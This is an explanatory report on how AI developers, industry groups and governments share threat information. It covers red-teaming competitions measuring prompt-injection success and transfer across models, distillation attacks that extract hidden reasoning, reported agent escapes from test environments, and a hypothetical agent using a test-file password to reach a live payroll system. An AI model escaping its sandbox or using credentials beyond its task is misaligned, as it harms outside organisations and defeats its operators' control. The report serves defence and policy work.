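Suppose Birch runs Alder's detector on 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious ones, or 90. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are malicious. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all.

In a test on 10,000 conversations, 100 of them malicious, the same detector would find 90 attacks and raise about 10 false alarms, so 90% of its flags would be right. A sender who reports only that percentage will mislead a recipient for whom attacks are much rarer. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful, because the recipient can combine them with its own estimate of how common attacks are, though both rates may change if the recipient's customers write differently.

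A second signal helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. Suppose Birch can also see whether an account used payment details linked to earlier abuse, which is true for 80% of malicious conversations and 1% of the others. If Birch investigates only conversations with both signals, it finds 72 of the attacks and has about 100 false alarms. About 42% of the flags are now correct, and checking all of them takes 14 hours. However, Birch no longer investigates 18 attacks that the detector had caught.

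Before any signal, the odds that a conversation is malicious are 1 to 99,999. A flag from the detector multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the payment signal multiplies them by 0.8/0.01 = 80. Together, the two signals raise the odds to about 0.72 to 1, a probability of about 42%.

Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the signals are independent. A second classifier trained on the same shared examples would probably flag the same harmless conversations, such as security students discussing attacks. If it flagged half of the 10,000 false alarms, and again 80% of the real attacks, only 1.4% of the conversations flagged by both classifiers would be real attacks. An exchange therefore gains more from members who contribute different kinds of evidence than from several detectors built on the same data.

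### What studies of threat feeds have found

Companies have bought and exchanged conventional threat feeds for years, mostly lists of network addresses, website addresses and file hashes. These lists overlap little. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and found that 73% of the addresses listed for scanning other machines appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% in each of the other categories, such as spam and malware. Accuracy was also a problem, since 21 of the 47 feeds included addresses belonging to popular websites, which a company blocking everything on the list would have cut off.

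Expensive feeds did not overlap much either. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attack groups tracked by both, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, and the second vendor listed them a month after the first on average. Yet the 14 professionals interviewed for the study worried less about missing indicators than about wasting analysts' time, which is understandable because so many alarms are false.

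A small overlap between vendors' lists may mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what the attackers do. If two vendors each list 1,000 addresses and share 40, each has found about 4% of what the other found. If they search independently, each has probably found about 4% of all the addresses, so the total is near 25,000. The total would be smaller if the vendors tend to look in different places. In either case, a defender learns more from both lists than from one if the entries are correct.

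Later studies suggest that more data has not solved the problem. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues examined about 6 million STIX objects published between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them. Of the entries on attackers, 19% contained errors. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. Companies that do share rules often share the same ones. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted 8.4 million occurrences of rules written in YARA, a format for recognising malicious files, across 1,853 collections. The great majority were duplicates, and new rules spread slowly.

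*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala et al., 2026) counted attacks instead of individual indicators and found a more encouraging result. Research from leading security vendors and one other type of public source together covered 92.6% of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure. Coverage may look so much better by this measure partly because two vendors can describe the same attack but list different addresses.

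That figure is too favourable, though, because Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if some public source had published a related signal by the day it happened, and they also counted warnings that came afterwards. They compared the attacks with 12 vulnerabilities, nearly all serious, that had no reported attack. The US National Vulnerability Database had entries for 11 of the 12, but for only 20% of the attacks. The database is useful for deciding what to patch, but it is a poor guide to who is about to attack.

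Sharing may add the most when a threat is new. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a large volunteer community that exchanged threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing defences already covered 58.4% of the web domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Attacks on LLMs are also fairly new, and established threat feeds were not designed for them.

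### Whether one developer's finding helps another

Even an accurate report is of limited use to Birch if the attack works only on Alder's model. Much of the evidence on whether attacks work across models comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers.

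Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system. The organisers hid the models' names. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes settled appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model.

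The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. Attacks that had worked on robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses.

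Dziemian and colleagues measured this pattern in more detail in a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models through hidden instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar imbalance. Attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

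The exact rates are uncertain. The comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. On the other hand, the researchers reran each attack word for word, whereas a real attacker would adjust it after a failure. Some attacks failed even when rerun on the model they had originally beaten. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

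Because of the direction in which attacks transfer, the company with the most robust model has the most valuable reports to share and the least to learn from other companies' reports. The large developer in the sharing game is in a similar position, since it already knows most of what its partners report. In the later competition, the only attacks transferred from other models that worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time came from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also makes.

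Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. Anthropic's rivals therefore did not receive the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, though many would have worked on their models. The team publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. This reduced the risk to closed models, but anyone running Qwen still had to defend against all 95.

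## The exchange among frontier AI developers

Anthropic could have passed those 44 attacks to its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members agreed in March 2025 to exchange this kind of information. Nothing public shows whether it did. The Forum had first tried sharing material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic described several jailbreaking weaknesses and OpenAI issued its threat intelligence reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The agreement also lets members exchange information they would not publish.

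### What members may share, and what they may do with it

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and reports of them may describe the attacker, the method or indicators of the attack. Capabilities of concern are a model's abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating autonomously.

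Ordinary cybersecurity exchanges have no close equivalent to the capabilities category. If a developer finds that its new model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, its rivals' models will probably be able to do the same before long. The developer may still hesitate to tell them, because doing so would reveal how capable its unreleased model is.

The agreement defines threats narrowly. A criminal who uses an open model to break into a hospital's network is not attacking a model, so the agreement covers the break-in only if it reveals a capability of concern.

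The Traffic Light Protocol controls who may see a report but not how they use it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers both and lists nine permitted uses, all restricted to safety and security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
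| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
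| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the company's own systems |

None of these would let a sales team tell customers about a rival's weakness. A developer also may not use a rival's examples simply to make its model better at programming, but that rule is harder to enforce. A company may train its model on shared examples of malicious code so that the model learns to refuse such requests, and the training might also improve its other programming, which only the company's own staff could notice.

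The Frontier Model Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has said little about how these systems work, and its *Publications* does not list the agreement. Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that the agreement is a voluntary "side agreement" and that every member is a party to it (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

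The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* gives the most concrete description of what its members exchange. Most of the information is technical and includes vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and safety classifiers. Classifiers are safer to share within a small, closed group than in public. In limited cases, members also exchange personal data, such as online identifiers, users' prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse. Confidentiality obligations limit the use of this data to safety and security.

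The Forum sets no fixed period for keeping personal data. People can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds about them, although it reserves the right to refuse in some circumstances. But a customer may never learn that one developer has sent their prompts to another, and so would not think to ask.

The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. It wants to bring together the teams that build defences and give them usable information about risks that more general channels handle badly. It argues that a vague mandate can bury members in reports of little value and leave the people who most need a warning without one, because nobody has the job of receiving it. Meserole similarly urged Congress to favour useful information over volume. The false alarms that a single imperfect detector produces partly support this argument. A narrow agreement is probably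 also easier to defend under competition law.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity, alongside the evaluation datasets. Some of the resulting material is too sensitive to publish, and the Forum hopes to distribute it privately to a wider group. In May it said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

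The Forum did not name any of those improvements. It also has not published how many reports members sent, either in total or by company or category, or how quickly a warning from one company led to a defence at another. In May it promised further updates over the coming months, but it had published no later report on the exchange by the end of July 2026.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of a fix can help an attacker find models that still lack it. Publishing totals is much less risky. Suppose the Forum announced that members had sent 120 reports in a year, that 40 of the reported attacks had worked on another member's model, and that the typical fix took nine days. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these invented figures, but outsiders could see whether the exchange was active and whether one developer's findings were useful to another. Without such figures,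 outsiders can only take the word of the Forum, which is funded by its members, that the agreement works.

The Forum intends to test the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The exchange would then cover more attacks, but a larger and more varied group makes it harder to notice a company that takes information without sharing any.

### The adversarial distillation case

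The best-documented example of rivals sharing information concerns the copying of their models through adversarial distillation. Developers commonly distill their own models by training a small "student" on the answers of a large "teacher" so that the student can run cheaply or on a phone. They can also give the student access to the teacher's internal calculations. In adversarial distillation, the copier has only the outputs of another developer's model, which it usually collects covertly.

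The issue became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly extracted large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic later barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude.

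The accusations became more specific in February 2026. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and was using distillation to build its next model. The same day, Google's threat intelligence group published its warning about attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities.

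Also on 23 February, the Frontier Model Forum issued a guide to the practice, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum is most concerned about attempts to collect a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning makes good training material because it shows how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, so copiers try to get the model to reveal it, or ask the model to criticise or grade other reasoning and explain its judgement. They also collect ordinary questions and answers in bulk. They most often want to copy a model's abilities in mathematics and science, programming and the use of software tools, image interpretation, and general reasoning.

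Each of these methods also has legitimate uses. A teacher may want a worked solution, and a software company testing a product may ask one model to grade another's answers. A single conversation therefore gives a developer little evidence of whether the use is legitimate. The volume of requests and coordination between accounts are more revealing, but one developer may see only part of either.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying and identify who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The same people said the sharing was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

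That account seems to conflict with Meserole's statement, reported by Just Security, that the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation. Both could be true if companies share technical traces of a campaign without discussing a joint response. In his written testimony of June 2026, Meserole described clearer guidance on distillation as especially valuable, but he did not resolve the discrepancy.

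### What the companies gain by combining their counts

Suppose three developers each investigate any group of linked accounts that sends at least 1,000 suspicious requests in a day. If a copier sends 700 a day to each developer, all three miss the campaign, even though the combined 2,100 requests are more than twice the threshold.

A developer could catch the same campaign alone by lowering its threshold from 1,000 suspicious-looking requests a day to 700, but it would then have to check more legitimate customers. If 20 legitimate customers exceed 1,000 requests on a typical day and 200 exceed 700, the lower threshold creates ten times as much unnecessary work.

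Pooling also slows a copier who knows the thresholds and stays just below them. If the three developers act separately, the copier can collect 999 answers a day from each, or 2,997 in total, and needs about 100 days to collect 300,000. If they apply the threshold of 1,000 to their combined count, the copier gets only 999 answers a day and needs about 300 days. A fourth developer outside the exchange would supply another 999 a day and cut the time to about 150 days, which is a good reason to admit more companies.

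This arithmetic works only if the developers know which accounts belong together. If a copier uses different payment details and network addresses with each company, the developers have no exact matches to find and would have to compare the timing or content of the requests instead. A legitimate business that sends 400 suspicious-looking requests to each of the three developers also reaches a combined 1,200, which exceeds a joint threshold of 1,000. A threshold of 1,500 would avoid flagging that business and still catch the original campaign, but it would also let a careful copier collect 50% more.

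### Protecting safety or protecting revenue

The companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so customers can run them cheaply, while the American companies rely on paid access to recover their heavy spending on data centres. An exchange that blocks distillation therefore also protects the American companies' prices.

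The companies reply that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is plausible given how distillation works. Filters and account monitoring are separate from the model, so a copier cannot reproduce them by training on its answers. The copy could learn to refuse harmful requests from examples of refusals, but a copier who asks mostly about mathematics and programming will collect few refusals and can delete them. The Forum warns that such copies can keep strong programming skills but little of the original's safety training. Meserole adds that once a copier publishes the weights, criminals of every kind can use the model and no developer can stop them.

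But a company that distils a model can still give the copy safety training, and a company that builds a powerful model from scratch can release it with no safeguards. How much harm distillation adds depends on how much of the copy's ability came from it. According to the Bloomberg report, the three American developers had not provided evidence of how far Chinese progress relies on distillation. They said the volume of large-scale data requests shows how common the attempts are, but it does not measure how much the student models learned.

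The safety and commercial reasons for preventing copying overlap most for abilities that are both dangerous and profitable, such as advanced programming. Copying a model's skill at writing advertisements costs its developer money but threatens nobody's safety, so on a strict reading of the permitted uses, members should not use the exchange to stop it. Yet the commercial interest also makes cooperation more likely, because each company gains directly from acting on the information it receives and has less reason to leave the work to others.

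Even good cooperation among developers would leave gaps. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes the industry's defences as necessary but insufficient and argues for government action. Citing Anthropic, it notes that large-scale distillation requires substantial computing power. Export controls on chips could therefore restrict a copier who has already collected a model's answers, which developers cannot do by closing accounts.

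### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A company's safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks, partly shows how willing it is to share information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance, which includes information sharing, and another scored the other three subject areas. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

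A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". For information sharing with other companies and governments, the frameworks that scored highest specify what the company will share and with whom.

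| Company | Score for information sharing | What its framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection, and to share dangerous capabilities with bodies such as the Forum |
| G42 | 90% | Threat intelligence for industry partners, and more detail for the government of the United Arab Emirates |
| Amazon | 75% | Threat patterns, indicators and responses, shared through the Forum and with government agencies |
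| Google DeepMind | 50% | Specific types of information, but for vaguely described recipients |
| OpenAI | 10% | Work with government and industry, without specifying what it would share |

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, scored 25% or less. Overall scores for the frameworks were low, ranging from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%, so Anthropic and G42 did much better on information sharing than on most other subjects. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. It assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

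The scores are a poor guide to what companies share. Anthropic and OpenAI are parties to the same Forum agreement, yet their scores are 80 percentage points apart, and OpenAI was the one that publicly confirmed sharing information on distillation. Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks and acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises.

A written promise still matters because outsiders can hold a company to it. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so, and its score for information sharing fell. Legal penalties could encourage more companies to weaken their commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to avoid firm promises.

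### The talks of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an organisation that would go well beyond voluntary sharing. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for a US body to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down.

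Amodei wanted frontier developers to agree on common safety standards and give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That month Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also confirmed that AI agents had escaped from isolated test environments and in some cases reached live systems. Such an escape can happen without an outside attacker. The Forum's agreement could cover it under model autonomy, but does not require a company to tell the others.

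On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the discussions had been going on for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. He and Lehane may have been referring to different things, since the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint decision to slow development.

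The companies at first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

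The model for the AI companies' own authority is FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel members that withhold required reports. The AI companies had not said what powers their authority would have. If it could punish companies for failing to report, it would address a weakness of voluntary sharing, which is that companies can stay silent, especially when they have something embarrassing to report. Without that power, its reporting standard would depend on companies' goodwill, as the Forum's exchange does.

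OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Nvidia and xAI do not belong to the Forum, and Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

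## Exchanges with other industries and with governments

Agreements among frontier developers do little to help a hospital when an intruder uses an open model to attack it. The hospital can warn others through its industry's information-sharing centre, or ISAC. ISACs now carry warnings about AI-assisted attacks.

### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs are non-profits. Member companies pay an annual fee, which commonly rises with company size and funds analysts, a secure website and mailing lists. ISACs vet applicants because a criminal posing as a small bank could otherwise read the warnings. Retailers set up their ISAC in 2014, after thieves stole card data from Target's customers.

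A hospital's monitoring software might show an intruder trying hundreds of known software flaws within minutes, much faster than a person could. The hospital sends its ISAC the network addresses, the order of the steps and the flaw the intruder exploited. An analyst finds similar reports from two other hospitals, removes all three hospitals' names, adds a Traffic Light Protocol label and sends every member an alert with addresses to block and a flaw to patch. Nothing in the attack is specific to medicine, so the analyst also sends the alert to the ISACs for banks and retailers. A supermarket chain can then patch the same flaw, even if it has never bought an AI product.

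The fee partly solves the free-rider problem. A firm that never reports anything still helps pay the analysts, who also collect information from public sources and security companies. But the fee can't make up for information that members withhold.

Removing the sender's name from an alert protects the sender much better in a large sharing centre than in a small one. The Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC, began in May 2026 with eight US telecoms companies, so a member that receives an anonymous alert knows it came from one of seven others. If the alert concerns cable networks, the likely sources are Charter, Comcast and Cox. An exchange for frontier AI developers would have the same problem, and the wording of a jailbreak may also reveal which model it was written for.

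Government warnings, which often reach members through these centres, can be slow. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November and CISA issued a broader alert on 30 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA named five attack frameworks and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first, and watch for bursts of activity or disabled security tools. It had responded to numerous incidents but did not say how many.

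MeriTalk also cites research by the security firm Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. An alert written by an analyst comes too late to protect the first victim, but it can still help organisations the attacker targets later.

### The channels in the United States

Several newer channels connect AI companies, other industries and the US government. They carry quite different things.

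| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Voluntary reports of incidents and flaws in AI systems | Warnings and coordinated responses | Published; use is optional |
| Government AI-ISAC, called for in July 2025 | AI security threats | Threat intelligence for critical industries | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| C2 ISAC, May 2026 | New vulnerabilities and attackers' behaviour, from telecoms companies | Warnings to members | Launched |
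| ANCHOR-CI, June 2026 | Views and threat information from infrastructure operators | Advice to the Department of Homeland Security | Framework approved |
| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Software flaws found with AI | Checked reports, and priorities for patching | Receiving reports |

CISA wrote its playbook for companies that develop, supply or adopt AI. According to the agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), these companies share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's group for working with companies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises the agency ran beforehand, in which officials and companies talked through simulated AI incidents that differed from ordinary intrusions.

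A company using the playbook reports what happened, which AI system was affected, how the attacker worked and what traces remain, and it marks how widely CISA may share the report. CISA compares the report with others, adds what it knows and warns its partners. In a serious case, it can bring the partners together to plan a response. Participation is voluntary. In its announcement, CISA (2025) says the process can help protect organisations "if adopted".

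The AI-ISAC was meant to be a permanent center for sharing information about AI threats. The AI Action Plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber office. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). At the same event, he said the administration wanted "to get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In its strategy for the years to 2030, issued in October, CISA promises in general terms to work with industry to secure AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G*.

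In October 2025 the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private body that works with information-sharing organisations, opened an "AI-ISAC" at its base at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida (EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025)). It has the same name as the centre in the Action Plan but is separate from it. If the government keeps the name, a company told to report an attack to "the AI-ISAC" could easily send confidential details to the wrong organisation.

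Gold Eagle, the most active of the federal efforts, handles flaws that people use AI to find in ordinary software. It would not cover jailbreaks, which are flaws in models. President Trump ordered the program on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced in July that it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

The main difficulty is the number of reports. If 40 companies scan the same open-source program with similar models and each finds the same five flaws, the volunteers who maintain the program receive 200 reports. At half an hour per report, they would spend 100 hours reading before fixing anything, whereas five merged reports would take two and a half hours. Gold Eagle checks submissions and removes duplicates before it opens a case in VINCE, the system CISA already uses to tell software makers about flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability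 Reporting*. A second difficulty is that a central store of reports on unpatched flaws is an obvious target for theft.

The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle with AI developers and operators of essential services. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said developers of open-source models were included but did not name them (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). Participation is voluntary, but Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* advises banks that their regulators may eventually consider whether they take part in Gold Eagle or use its findings.

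ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, is a set of councils in which companies and officials talk. It replaced a council that the Department of Homeland Security closed in early 2025. Infrastructure operators and government bodies can form four types of council, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). AFCEA reported that ANCHOR-CI is open to "emerging industries" it considers necessary, which could allow AI developers to join.

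Companies may still be reluctant to discuss sensitive matters with the government. Industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some of these matters with it after the old council closed, and the new council lacks the old one's liability protections (Smart Cities Dive). Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the healthcare industry's ISAC, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). The think tank FDD (2026) also worried that new regional and cross-sector councils would give small security teams more meetings on subjects they already discuss elsewhere.

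The telecoms companies set up C2 ISAC for private companies only, with a board of members' security chiefs (IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*). Their industry already had a centre, but it operated within a government coordination office. C2 ISAC gives members a private venue for sensitive discussions, but they still need the government for classified intelligence about foreign spies, one of the threats that led them to set up the centre.

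AI developers can also work directly with an existing centre. In September 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with the Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC for US state and local governments, to explore how AI could improve their defences (Center for Internet Security (2026)). That ISAC lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now depends on membership fees, which small towns struggle to pay. The pilot offers the ISAC's members a useful tool but does not commit OpenAI to tell them about attacks on its models.

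### A new centre for AI, or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, welcomed the Action Plan's interest in threat intelligence but not its plan for a new body. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues for using the existing centres, which have vetted members, working systems and analysts whom companies trust. A new centre would need years to build all of these and would compete for the same fees and the same few specialists.

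This case is strongest for attacks in which intruders use AI as a tool. CISA found that the new attack frameworks use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, so a hospital mostly needs the advice its ISAC would have given anyway. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said that AI-assisted attacks may turn out to be much the same as before ("phishing is still phishing") or different enough to need their own channels (CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

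Attacks on models are harder to fit into the existing system. ISACs group companies by industry, but a prompt injection that works on one widely used model can affect a bank, an airline and a law firm on the same day. Each company might report to a different centre, or to none, so no centre would see the pattern. The model's developer may not belong to any of these centres.

Researchers who find such flaws already have trouble reporting them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that the organisations receiving reports collect different information and classify harms in incompatible ways. Reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it faster to report to another, so researchers have to contact each one separately. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead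 of being reported to developers.

A small AI centre that collected flaws in models and sent its findings to the existing ISACs would meet most of the objections on both sides. It would need specialists who can test a jailbreak and developers as members, but not its own contacts in every hospital and bank. It would probably have very little to offer if the large developers did not join.

Other countries have so far relied on general cyber exchanges. The NCSC's Early Warning service is free to British organisations and mostly sends them information, so it doesn't depend on members' reports as an ISAC does. The EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial firms do the same, but they must tell their supervisors when they join an exchange. In Singapore, the financial industry's ISAC set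 up a centre for Asia and the Pacific with the country's central bank. These exchanges can all carry warnings about AI-assisted attacks, but none was designed to collect reports of flaws in models.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies produced the most detailed design for an exchange about AI incidents. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of security tests and reached other organisations' live systems. On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had announced the week before, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

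The draft covers developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and tool suppliers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers. Members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits another party's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an event even if it believed its agent was in a simulation.

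| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies exposed customers |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on repairs |

TinyFish's newsletter article on the draft, *Flight recorders without immunity*, reports the 72-hour step, and Axios reports the others. The stages address one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to reporting rules, since a company doesn't have to finish its analysis before the first deadline. But SAFE goes beyond what the Forum means by simple information sharing, because members, who join voluntarily, accept something close to a reporting duty.

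Suppose Alder asks an agent to break into a copy of a payroll system. The agent finds a working password in a test file and uses it to log in to the real payroll provider. Alder tells the provider and sends SAFE a confidential report. It also keeps the prompts, the agent's permissions and the record of its actions. SAFE's analysts find that two other companies had left working passwords in test files. They publish a test that searches for live credentials before an agent starts, and a rule that blocks connections to outside addresses. Birch adopts both without learning which company had the accident.

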